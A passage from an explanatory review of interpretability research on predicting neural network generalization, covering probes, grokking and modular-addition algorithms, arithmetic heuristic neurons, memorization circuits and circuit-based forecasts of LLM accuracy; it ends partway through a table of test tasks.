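Mehri and Schütze started with a model that could already identify which continent various places are in. They gave each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned the model on statements that linked places to animals. The statements were presented as facts about a novel and didn't mention continents. The test was whether a model that had learned to link Paris with the crab would also link Munich with the crab, which it could do only by using what it had learned about the two cities before fine-tuning.

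The experiment covered 70 relations, such as a place and its continent or a company and its headquarters city, in 11 language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly for every relation, but accuracy on the held-out places or companies varied widely.

The forecast used a probe on the model before fine-tuning. The probe reduced the activations for a name such as "Paris" to 16 numbers and predicted the original answer, "Europe", from a weighted sum of them. Mehri and Schütze fitted the probe on some names and scored it on others, using none of the names reserved for the final test. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with the fine-tuned model's accuracy across relations at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the number of answers and training examples, how often the names occur in a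 large collection of text, and how well the model could state the original facts.

The last control is the most interesting because a model's ability to state a fact is the obvious behavioral baseline. That ability correlated with generalization at 0.63 to 0.74, but the correlation fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy. A model can therefore know two relations equally well but generalize better from one than from the other, and the probe helps predict the difference.

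The probe also helped predict which wrong answers a fine-tuned model gave. A model that linked Munich with the zebra, for example, was treating Munich as if it were in Asia. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers. The original model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% when shuffled. Most errors remained unexplained, but the results suggest that fine-tuning builds on the structure the probe detects.

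Mehri and Schütze's evidence is correlational because they didn't vary how linearly readable a relation was. Yang and Park did intervene, but couldn't identify which property of a good representation made it good. The large gap between the two studies' forecasts may partly reflect what they compared. Relations as different as a town's continent and its population probably vary more in how a model encodes them than the same set of cities does across random seeds, and larger differences are easier to detect. In both studies, the useful probe tested whether an answer the task depended on could be read from the representation, rather than measuring its general shape.

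### From a population to a single model

Li and colleagues could tell that hierarchical heads were a sign of the nested rule because they had tested many models on out-of-distribution strings. Someone with a single deployed model can find an attention pattern in it, but can't learn from that model alone which behavior usually accompanies the pattern.

One solution is to use the correlation measured in other models. The tests on unfamiliar settings are a small step in this direction, since the attention patterns still helped when the forecast was based on models with a different depth or weight decay. But those models were otherwise almost identical and had trained on the same data. Going from small transformers to a commercial language model would be a much larger step. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to be less informative in larger models, where their roles are less isolated,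 and point out that interpretable structure is harder to find when nobody knows in advance which rules a model might follow.

Another approach is to compare many similar cases within one model. Mehri and Schütze had 70 relations for each model, so in principle a developer could fine-tune a model on some of its relations, measure how well the probe forecasts the results, and then use the probe to forecast the rest. This works only when there are many similar cases with known outcomes. A developer worried about how a model will behave in an emergency may have no comparable emergencies to learn from.

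Results from individual language models are so far less encouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unexpected behavior in language models and edits the prompts to see what changes it. They then had AI agents predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. The experiments didn't test signs drawn from a population of similar models. Those might do better, but they would have to improve on what a careful reader can already predict from the transcript.

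## Algorithms, lookup and heuristics inside networks

The attention patterns in the previous section helped predict which rule a model would follow, but they did not show how the model carried out the rule. Researchers who study circuits try to reconstruct that computation. A complete reconstruction would show whether a network computes its answers or recalls them, and would let researchers work out by hand what it would do with a new input.

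So far, researchers have most completely reconstructed the computations of tiny networks trained on a single task, some of which learned an exact algorithm. Pretrained language models tend to mix partial rules, stored answers and computation, which makes their behavior much harder to predict.

### Grokking on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reconstructed how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. They withheld sums from training at random. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on the same task, the withheld sums formed a square of neighbors, and GPT-2 got them wrong.

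Their network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low, so someone who tested it after 5,000 passes through the training data would have thought it was a lookup table. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalization after memorization "grokking".

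The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by adding their angles. For a modulus P and a whole number k (the frequency), each step around the circle is an angle w = 2πk/P. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, then combines them with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

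sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. With k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

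With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. A second frequency widens the gap. With k = 5, each hour is a 150° turn, so neighboring hours are far apart on the circle.

| Candidate answer to 8 + 6 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

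The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. Ablating those five reduced its performance to chance, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. The researchers also found the trigonometric identities in the weights and could replace parts of the network with the formulas, which makes this unusually strong evidence for a claim about a network's procedure.

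To trace how the algorithm had developed, they then removed the five frequencies from the network's output at each stage of training and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized and did not depend on the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it depended on them more and more, but its accuracy on new pairs did not yet improve. That accuracy jumped in a final "cleanup" phase, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized solution, which had been hampering the general algorithm.

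For thousands of passes, the network contained a growing general algorithm that an ordinary test could not detect. Someone who had seen it forming could have predicted that the network would generalize later. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to watch only because they had already examined the finished network, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come. Their networks also did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, and with enough training data, they generalized to new pairs as soon as they learned the training pairs.

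### A second correct algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks very similar to this one often use a different algorithm, called "Pizza". The "Clock" algorithm described above has to multiply sines and cosines of the two numbers. The "Pizza" algorithm begins by averaging the two points on the circle, which requires no multiplication.

For 8 + 6, the average of the points at 240° and 180° lies in the direction of 210°. For 9 + 5, which also gives 2, the average of 270° and 150° lies in the same direction but closer to the center. For 11 + 3, the average lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 30°. All pairs with the same remainder fall on one line through the center, like a cut across a pizza, so the network can identify the answer from the line. The score for a candidate c is

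|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the average from the center, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. For 10 + 4, the average is at the center, so it contains no information about the sum. A network that uses this algorithm therefore needs other frequencies at which the same two numbers are not opposite each other.

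Networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as the researchers varied network width and attention strength. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

Like column addition and counting up in the first section, both algorithms can answer every sum correctly. Knowing which one a network uses could still help predict where it is fragile. The formula implies that if someone damaged one of the network's frequencies, its errors would depend on the difference between the two numbers in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network.

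Whether these count as two procedures or one is also debatable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task. But earlier work had found that different training settings produced different circuits, and that simple networks without attention used far more frequencies than transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the features that emerge from random initialization to what it calls a lottery ticket mechanism.

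Modular addition can't show which of these networks would handle longer numbers, because each number from 0 to 112 is a separate symbol and the networks have no symbol for 113. Even the pairs left out of training are in-distribution.

### Which procedures extend to longer inputs

The theory of length generalization starts from a mismatch between transformers and tasks that seem to require one step per symbol. Suppose the task is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. An automaton, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state, can do this for strings of any length by switching between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the symbols at once, so it can't take one step per symbol on a long string.

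In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Bingbin Liu and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can reproduce any finite automaton in far fewer steps than the automaton itself takes. For strings of length T, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of T, and for a large class of automata it doesn't have to grow at all. In the odd-or-even task, for example, the network can count all the 1s in a single step and then determine whether the count is odd.

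The last step limits generalization, because a network trained on strings with at most 40 ones has never had to classify the number 41. Liu and colleagues' transformers were almost perfect on strings like those in training, but did worse on longer strings and on strings with an unusual proportion of 1s. The transformers generalized better when the researchers trained them to write down the state after each symbol and biased their attention toward recent symbols. Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a computation with fewer steps than the string has symbols. Such a shortcut is a correct procedure at the lengths used in training, unlike the location shortcut in the stars and moons example.

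Hattie Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that transformers tend to extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. RASP-L is a small programming language limited to operations that transformers can easily learn.

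Transformers generalized string copying to longer strings when no symbol appeared twice, but not when symbols repeated. If every symbol is unique, a short program can copy the string by finding the last symbol it wrote in the original and writing the one that follows. If symbols repeat, that search can match several places, so the program also has to keep track of its position.

Ordinary addition is hard for a similar reason. The program has to match up digits by their positions, and the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry that starts at the units digits. Zhou and colleagues labeled matching digits and wrote the answer from the units digit first, which made a short program possible. With these changes, transformers could add longer numbers than they had seen in training.

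Researchers can use this conjecture to forecast generalization from the task and training data alone, so it is another baseline for forecasts that use a network's internals. Its main weakness is that somebody has to find the short program, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

Xinting Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. The learner considers all transformers that give the right answer on every input up to half of some maximum length and chooses one that is close to the simplest by a particular measure. If the task has a suitable program that uses positions only in restricted ways, the learner will be right on all inputs up to the full length once the maximum is large enough. The proof doesn't establish how large the maximum must be. It also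 doesn't show that ordinary training finds the simplest transformer, or one that gets every shorter input right.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025) asked in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* how long the training inputs need to be for a learner that always chooses the least complex rule that fits its data. If the true rule is an automaton with n states, the learner needs to see only all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols. The odd-or-even automaton has two states, so strings of one and two symbols would be enough.

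Transformers fail at this task after training on much longer strings. The automaton is extremely simple when run one symbol at a time, but not when a transformer has to compute its result in a few layers. Predicting that a network will learn "the simplest rule" is therefore useful only if "simplest" means easiest for that network to compute.

### Addition in pretrained models

Large language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether such models learn an algorithm or memorize answers. They studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

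They first replaced parts of a model's activations with activations from a different problem, to see which parts affected the answer. A few attention heads brought information about the numbers to the last position in the prompt. The later layers then produced the answer at that position, and about 200 neurons per layer were enough to account for most of this computation.

Next, they recorded how strongly each important neuron responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron responded when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to a particular remainder, a pattern of digits, or two identical numbers. The researchers listed the kinds of pattern they could recognize and had a program compare each neuron with the list. The program labeled a neuron with a pattern if the problems that activated the neuron overlapped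 by more than 60% with the problems that fit the pattern. It labeled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation.

Each of these neurons is a heuristic, and the model gets the answer by adding up their effects. The following table shows a simplified version for 226 − 68, using three heuristics that each add 1 to the score of every number that fits it.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
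|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 170 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three.

Nikankin and colleagues used ablation to test whether the labels explained the model's answers or only described the neurons. Disabling all neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the type, and by less on other problems. Disabling neurons of several types that fit the same problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling an equal number of neurons whose types did not fit it.

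They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many memorized rules, rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. The evidence that the models combine many rules is good, but the contrast with an algorithm is less clear, because the Clock algorithm also adds up partial evidence. Each of its frequencies favors some answers over others, and only the total singles out the right one. However, the Clock applies the same formula to every pair of numbers, while a neuron in Llama3-8B may respond to most problems with an even first number but not to others, for no apparent reason.

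Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems that matched too few heuristics, but the problems it got wrong matched slightly more heuristics on average than those it got right. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker. Counting the heuristics that match a problem is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will solve it. The researchers studied only models that process a number such as 226 as a single symbol, and they note that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

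### Predicting errors from two cues

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found a case where a few heuristics predict a model's errors well. They asked language models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. A model could answer by converting both to the same unit, or by combining two rough cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger).

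The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. This alone doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since a model that converted units imprecisely would also be less accurate on close comparisons. The researchers therefore fitted simple statistical models to predict how strongly a language model would prefer one quantity over the other. The table shows how much of the variation in one language model's preferences each set of features explained on comparisons not used for fitting. A comparison counts as close if the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

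| Features | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True difference between the quantities | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

The two cues don't depend on how close the quantities are. They are the same for "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", because in both the left side has the larger number and the right side has the larger unit. A model that used only these cues would choose the same side both times and get one comparison wrong. This is the kind of specific forecast required in the first section.

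Sasaki and colleagues also replaced the parts of the model's activations that seemed to represent the two cues. This changed the model's answers in the predicted direction more reliably than replacing the parts that represented the converted quantities. So there is causal evidence that the model uses the cues, as well as a good statistical fit.

The test is a limited guide to how the model will generalize. The researchers fitted the statistical models to the language model's own preferences on 20,000 similar comparisons, so the test comparisons were new but came from the same distribution. They also studied only short answers, and a model that writes out its reasoning could convert the units explicitly.

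### The same neurons in symbols, text and code

A heuristic found in one format would be more useful for predicting a model's behavior if the model also used it in other formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code.

The most important neurons in each of the three formats, identified separately, included a compact set common to all three. Ablating this set made the models' arithmetic deteriorate rapidly. The models could still add and subtract almost as well as before when only the other neurons in the later layers were ablated.

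The models still did much better in some formats than in others. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of multiplication problems written as code, 75.4% written as symbols and 65.3% written as word problems. Knowing that it uses the same neurons for all three formats would not have let us predict these differences.

To find out why the model failed, the researchers took problems that it solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how the shared neurons are activated, not from the use of a different circuit.

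That is probably right, but the copied activations came from a correct solution to the same problem, in the layers where the model produces its answer. Copying them may therefore just copy the answer. The experiment doesn't show why the neurons were activated incorrectly. For example, an earlier part of the model might have encoded the word problem incorrectly, and that part could well differ between formats.

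The neurons' roles were also less consistent than their locations. A single neuron can fit several types of heuristic, and on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons fit exactly the same types in all three formats. But the types a neuron fit in any two formats overlapped by 75% on average. Nikankin and colleagues' account of symbolic arithmetic is therefore a reasonable starting point for predicting how these models handle code or text, but it would need checking in each format.

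### Stored answers

Language models can also recall long passages word for word, which is a clear case of lookup. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied 4,047 Wikipedia passages that a small model, GPT-Neo-125m, could continue perfectly. They shortened the opening of each passage until the model wrote something else instead of reciting it. This let them look for the components that start the recitation and compare them with those that keep it going.

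The circuit for starting a recitation could also control whether it continued. Disrupting this circuit reduced how often the model chose the next memorized word from 97% to about 13%. The circuits for continuing were poor at controlling the start. Whether the model recites a passage may therefore depend on a small circuit that triggers recitation, and a forecast would have to account for whether a new prompt activates it. These circuits worked well only with the pairs of examples the researchers had constructed, and much less well under other forms of ablation, so they may not be the complete mechanism.

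Stored answers can also depend on the computation they contradict. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition, with random wrong answers for 5% of the training sums. A network has to memorize the wrong answers to fit them.

The network learned in the opposite order from the grokking networks. It first learned to add, and for a while it got the first digit right even on sums whose training answers were wrong. It later learned those wrong answers but remained almost perfect on new sums.

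Du and colleagues then checked which digit the network ranked highest at each layer when it was about to give a memorized wrong answer. Just before the last layer, the correct digit ranked highest about half the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the network switched almost entirely to the memorized digit, so it had often computed the right answer before overriding it.

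The network memorized wrong answers by making small exceptions to its existing heuristics. For instance, it had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is really 7564. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums between 7000 and 9000. After memorization, it still responded strongly to most of these sums, but its response to 3536 + 4028 had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the neurons' activations to their values before memorization, the network mostly lost the wrong answers and kept its ability to add.

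Their second task asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When the researchers removed information about the mentor from the activations, the network got worse at the questions it answered by reasoning. To a lesser extent, it also got worse at recalling wrong answers it had memorized, even though it could have memorized them without working out who Adam's mentor is.

These results make it risky to classify a model as either memorizing or computing. A network that answers 6108 to 3536 + 4028 would probably answer 3537 + 4028 correctly, because the exception applies to one sum and the network is almost perfect on new ones. Anyone who concluded from the first answer that the network can't add would predict the second incorrectly. However, Du and colleagues studied small networks with few wrong answers in their training data, and they acknowledge that generalization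 would eventually collapse if there were enough wrong answers.

### Correct components that lose out

A model can also get an answer wrong even when it contains components that reliably favor the right one. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, asked seven language models to finish short lines of code with the right number of closing parentheses, from one to four. All the models could close one or two. Every version of GPT-2 they tested scored 0% on lines that needed four.

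The researchers checked which number of parentheses each attention head and neuron favored. Most components that did well were reliable for only one of the four numbers. A few were reliable for several, and one attention head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost 100% of the time for all four, compared with 96% for the whole model. The head had a somewhat easier test, because the researchers scored it only on choosing among the four possible endings, while the model had to choose from its entire vocabulary.

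They then strengthened the most reliable heads by multiplying their outputs by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. The model already contained the information needed for the right answer, but less reliable components had outweighed it.

The effect was smaller in arithmetic. The best result was for Pythia-6.9b, whose multiplication accuracy rose from 14.4% to 34.7%. GPT-2 XL still got every addition problem wrong. This suggests that some failures come from interference and others from the lack of any component that can do the task. The parentheses results may also be unusually good because, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge, the examples were synthetic. They all followed a few templates, so a head that was reliable on them might not be reliable in ordinary code.

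Before researchers intervened, GPT-2 XL failed every time even though it had reliable attention heads. Finding a correct mechanism in a model is therefore not enough to predict that the model will succeed.

### Forecasting from a mixture

If a model's answer comes from many components whose effects simply add up, the score for an answer c to an input x is

score(c | x) = Σᵢ mᵢ(x) · vᵢ(c)

Here vᵢ(c) is how much component i promotes the answer c when it is active, and mᵢ(x) is how strongly the input x activates it. For a single neuron, vᵢ(c) is fixed after training, and researchers can estimate it from the weights. But mᵢ(x) changes with the input. Researchers can measure it by running the model on x, but that run also produces the answer they want to forecast. To forecast the answer without running the model, they have to predict mᵢ(x) from a description such as "responds to results between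 150 and 180", which may fail on inputs unlike those they used to write it.

This explains why Sasaki and colleagues' forecasts did so well. They needed only two cues, both easy to calculate for any pair of quantities. Forecasting a particular wrong answer to 226 − 68 would require estimating the activations of thousands of neurons, including their unexplained gaps. The formula is also a simplification. Rai, Moran and colleagues point out that it may overlook components that suppress others instead of adding to the total.

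Ablation can be misleading in a mixture too, because of backup components like those Li and colleagues suspected in their parenthesis models. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to solve the parentheses task.

A circuit that accounts for a model's performance can still combine separate procedures. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box. They measured how much of the model's performance remained when they disabled everything outside a circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found from the addition problems alone preserved 92% of the model's performance on addition and none on the boxes. But a circuit found from the mixed problems preserved 92% on addition and 70% on the boxes. Someone who saw only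 the results for the second circuit could have concluded that the model used one procedure for both tasks.

The same thing can happen within a task. Rai, Geva and Yao compared 136 pairs of variants, such as questions about the first or the eighth object in a list. The circuit found for each variant also worked well on the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked well on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. In one model, the circuit for the first object preserved 93% of the model's performance on questions about that object but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

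Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping examples by which connections in the network contribute to the answer, then looking for a separate circuit in each group. This cleanly separated unrelated tasks and the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer at all. For most other pairs, it was not consistently better than dividing the examples at random. The method also requires running the model on every example before grouping it, and they leave open how to assign new examples to the groups. Until that is solved, a researcher could describe every procedure in a model accurately and still not know which one it will use on a new example.

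## Using circuits to forecast success and failure

Researchers may be able to detect when a model switches procedures between inputs without fully understanding either procedure. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed comparing the circuits a model uses for different parts of the same task. In the odd-or-even task from the previous section, a model that applies one algorithm at every length might handle very long strings, but a model that learns a separate algorithm for each length must eventually fail because it can store only a limited number of them.

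### Circuit stability

Sun treats a language model as a network of connections between its components. For each connection e, the "soft circuit" records how much the model's loss (its error on the task) rises on average when e is removed:

c(e) = average of [loss without e − loss with e]

The circuit is soft because every connection gets a number, whereas an ordinary circuit either includes or omits each connection. Testing each connection separately would take too long, so Sun estimates the numbers with a faster method.

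To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the connections by their importance in each and calculates the correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The model's stability on the task is the average correlation over pairs of subtasks. If there are several ways to divide up the task, Sun uses the lowest average.

The main study used gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters and more than 79,000 connections. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. Linking the subtasks whose correlation was at least 0.6 produced roughly five families:

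- both numbers have the same number of digits
- the numbers differ in length by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, which suggests that the model uses some of the same components for all addition. As the threshold approaches 1, every subtask becomes its own family. But the five families found at 0.6 were also separate on a map of the soft circuits made without a threshold, so they don't result only from that choice.

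Addition gives the same answer in either order, so a model with a general procedure should do equally well when the two numbers are swapped. Gemma used different circuits depending on whether the first or second number was longer, so Sun expected its accuracy to depend on their order. Accuracy did differ, and it tended to be higher when the longer number came first. For some pairs of lengths, the gap was more than 20 percentage points.

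Accuracy also dropped steeply between some neighboring subtasks in different families, but declined smoothly within a family. For two families, Sun fitted a curve in which errors accumulate with the number of digits, and it explained over 99% of the variation. The close fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the curve has three adjustable parameters and each of these families has only eight subtasks.

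A second study tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. Parentheses don't change the value of an expression such as "not (not True)", yet phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits with and without them. Adding parentheses lowered its accuracy by 40% and tended to flip its answers. Parentheses can change the value of expressions that also contain "and", since "not False and False" is false and "not (False and False)" is true. On these expressions, the circuits again differed, but accuracy was much more stable.

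Using different circuits for different inputs therefore accompanied failure in one case and success in the other. Sun's explanation is that a good model should change circuits only when the task calls for different steps. This is reasonable, but it means a stability score can't be used to forecast success or failure until someone has worked out which inputs a good procedure would treat alike.

In the third study, Sun asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether statements about sports were plausible. The task had no obvious subtasks, so Sun divided the questions into five groups at random. Both accuracy and stability rose when the models wrote a chain of thought. However, random groups differ only by chance, and Sun acknowledges that comparing them in some sense measures how much the soft circuits vary from sample to sample. The comparison provides little evidence about whether the models treat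 different kinds of question alike.

### A forecast or a correlation found afterwards

Sun writes that instability "correlates" with changes in accuracy and indicates a "potential causal link". This wording fits the addition study better than "forecast", because Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same 64 subtasks and held none out for testing. The circuits did give a reason to expect a gap in accuracy between a sum and its reverse, but not how large the gap would be or which order would be harder.

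The study also lacks a baseline, such as the obvious one of predicting accuracy from the total number of digits, since longer sums are harder. That baseline couldn't explain the gap in accuracy between a sum and its reverse, which have the same digits, so the circuits might well predict better. Testing this would require predicting accuracy on subtasks that weren't used to find the families.

Some of the differences between soft circuits may also be noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG, the approximation Sun used, finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new samples from the same data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes this partly to importance scores that vary from one input to the next, and argues that small fluctuations grow when researchers average over a limited sample and then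 apply a cutoff. Soft circuits don't use a cutoff, but they still depend on a limited sample. Comparing soft circuits from two samples of the same addition subtask would show how much of the difference between subtasks is real.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied several defensible choices in the analysis of one model on one task. The resulting circuits differed a great deal from one another, but less than random circuits of the same size, so they are not pure noise.

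### One circuit, several formats

A stronger test is to find a circuit on one kind of problem and use it to predict accuracy on another. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models attempted the same addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

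To find each model's circuit for digits, the researchers compared its answers to pairs of problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They kept the 1% of units that did most to make the model favor its answer to the first problem over its answer to the second. This doesn't require an answer key, because the comparison uses whatever answers the model gives. They then measured how strongly the same units contributed when the problem was written in words.

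The English circuit shared the most units with the digit circuit, followed by Spanish and then Italian, and accuracy followed the same order. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, but the Italian correlation was not statistically significant.

The circuit also helped predict which individual problems a model would get right, though failure was easier to predict than success. The model almost always got a worded problem wrong if it barely engaged the digit circuit. It was more likely to be right when the problem did engage the circuit, but could still fail. This fits the previous section's result that GPT-2 XL contained reliable attention heads but never closed four parentheses correctly.

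De Varda and colleagues compared the circuit with other predictors of which problems Llama-3.1-8B would get right. The circuit did at least as well as two probes trained on 2,000 labeled problems. But the model's uncertainty about its next word, which is much easier to measure, explained more of the variation than the circuit did.

| Format | Explained by the circuit | Explained by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
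| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The circuit still added information beyond uncertainty. It predicted accuracy only if the researchers found it using problems the model could solve, since a circuit found from wrong answers to problems written in digits didn't predict accuracy on problems written in words. The researchers don't know what the units compute, so they can't say why using them helps.

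### Finding a variable inside a model

Huang and colleagues first describe the steps that solve a task, then look for those steps in the model. In one task, the model must decide whether a price falls within a range. The steps are to check whether the price is above the lower limit, check whether it is below the upper limit, and answer "yes" only if both are true.

To find where the model stores the result of a check, they use interchange interventions. They run the model on two prompts, copy part of its activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. Suppose they copy the result of the lower check:

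| Run | Above the lower limit? | Below the upper limit? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: is $2 between $3 and $9? | no | yes | no |
| Second: is $9 between $4 and $8? | yes | no | no |
| First run with the second's lower check | yes | yes | yes |

If the copied activations carry the result of the lower check, the model should now answer "yes" to the first question. Both original answers were "no", so copying the second run's final answer could not produce a "yes".

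The result of a check is usually spread over many neurons. Huang and colleagues therefore use a method called Distributed Alignment Search, which looks for a few directions in the space of activations. The intervention is

h_new = h_first + P(h_second − h_first)

where h stands for the activations at one place in the model and P keeps only the part that lies along the chosen directions. The search adjusts the directions until as many swaps as possible give the answer that the account implies. The share of swaps that do so is the interchange intervention accuracy.

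In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the search worked best at layers 8 to 10 for the lower check and layers 11 and 12 for the upper one. It also suggested that when a price fails the lower check, the model may answer "no" without doing the upper check, a detail missing from the original account.

### From a variable to a forecast

Huang and colleagues turn a located variable into a forecast in two ways. The stronger method, counterfactual simulation, has five steps:

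1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on the new prompt, record its answer, and save the activations that carry the variable.
3. Copy those activations into runs on several of the collected prompts.
4. Work out from the account what the model should answer in each of these runs, and compare this with what it does answer.
5. Use the share of matches as the score. A higher score means that the answer to the new prompt is more likely to be right.

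The reasoning is that if the model has clearly computed the lower check, the result should have the expected effect in any other prompt, whereas the effect should be less consistent if the unfamiliar wording has disrupted the computation. But if the model clearly computes the wrong result, such as that $2 is more than $3, its activations could still pass this test every time, at least when the researchers infer the variable's value from the model's own answer.

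Value probing takes less compute because it avoids the extra runs. The researchers use the collected prompts to train a classifier that identifies the variable's value, such as whether the price passes the lower check, from the chosen directions. They then apply the classifier to the new prompt and, if its confidence is low, predict that the model's answer is wrong.

A confidence score needs only the probabilities the model gives to its output, while an ordinary correctness probe needs right and wrong answers to train on. Counterfactual simulation and value probing don't need any wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare, but they do need an account of the task and pairs of prompts for locating its variables. Counterfactual simulation also needs the model's answer to the new prompt, so it can be used only after the model has answered.

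### Results on changed prompts

The researchers tested the methods on five tasks, changing the prompts in ways that kept the task the same but made the model less accurate.

| Task | Variable | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Result of each check | Different currency; typos |
| Which name appears only once in a sentence? | Position of the name | Chinese names; new wording |
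| Which country is a city in? | The country | Japanese template; different examples |
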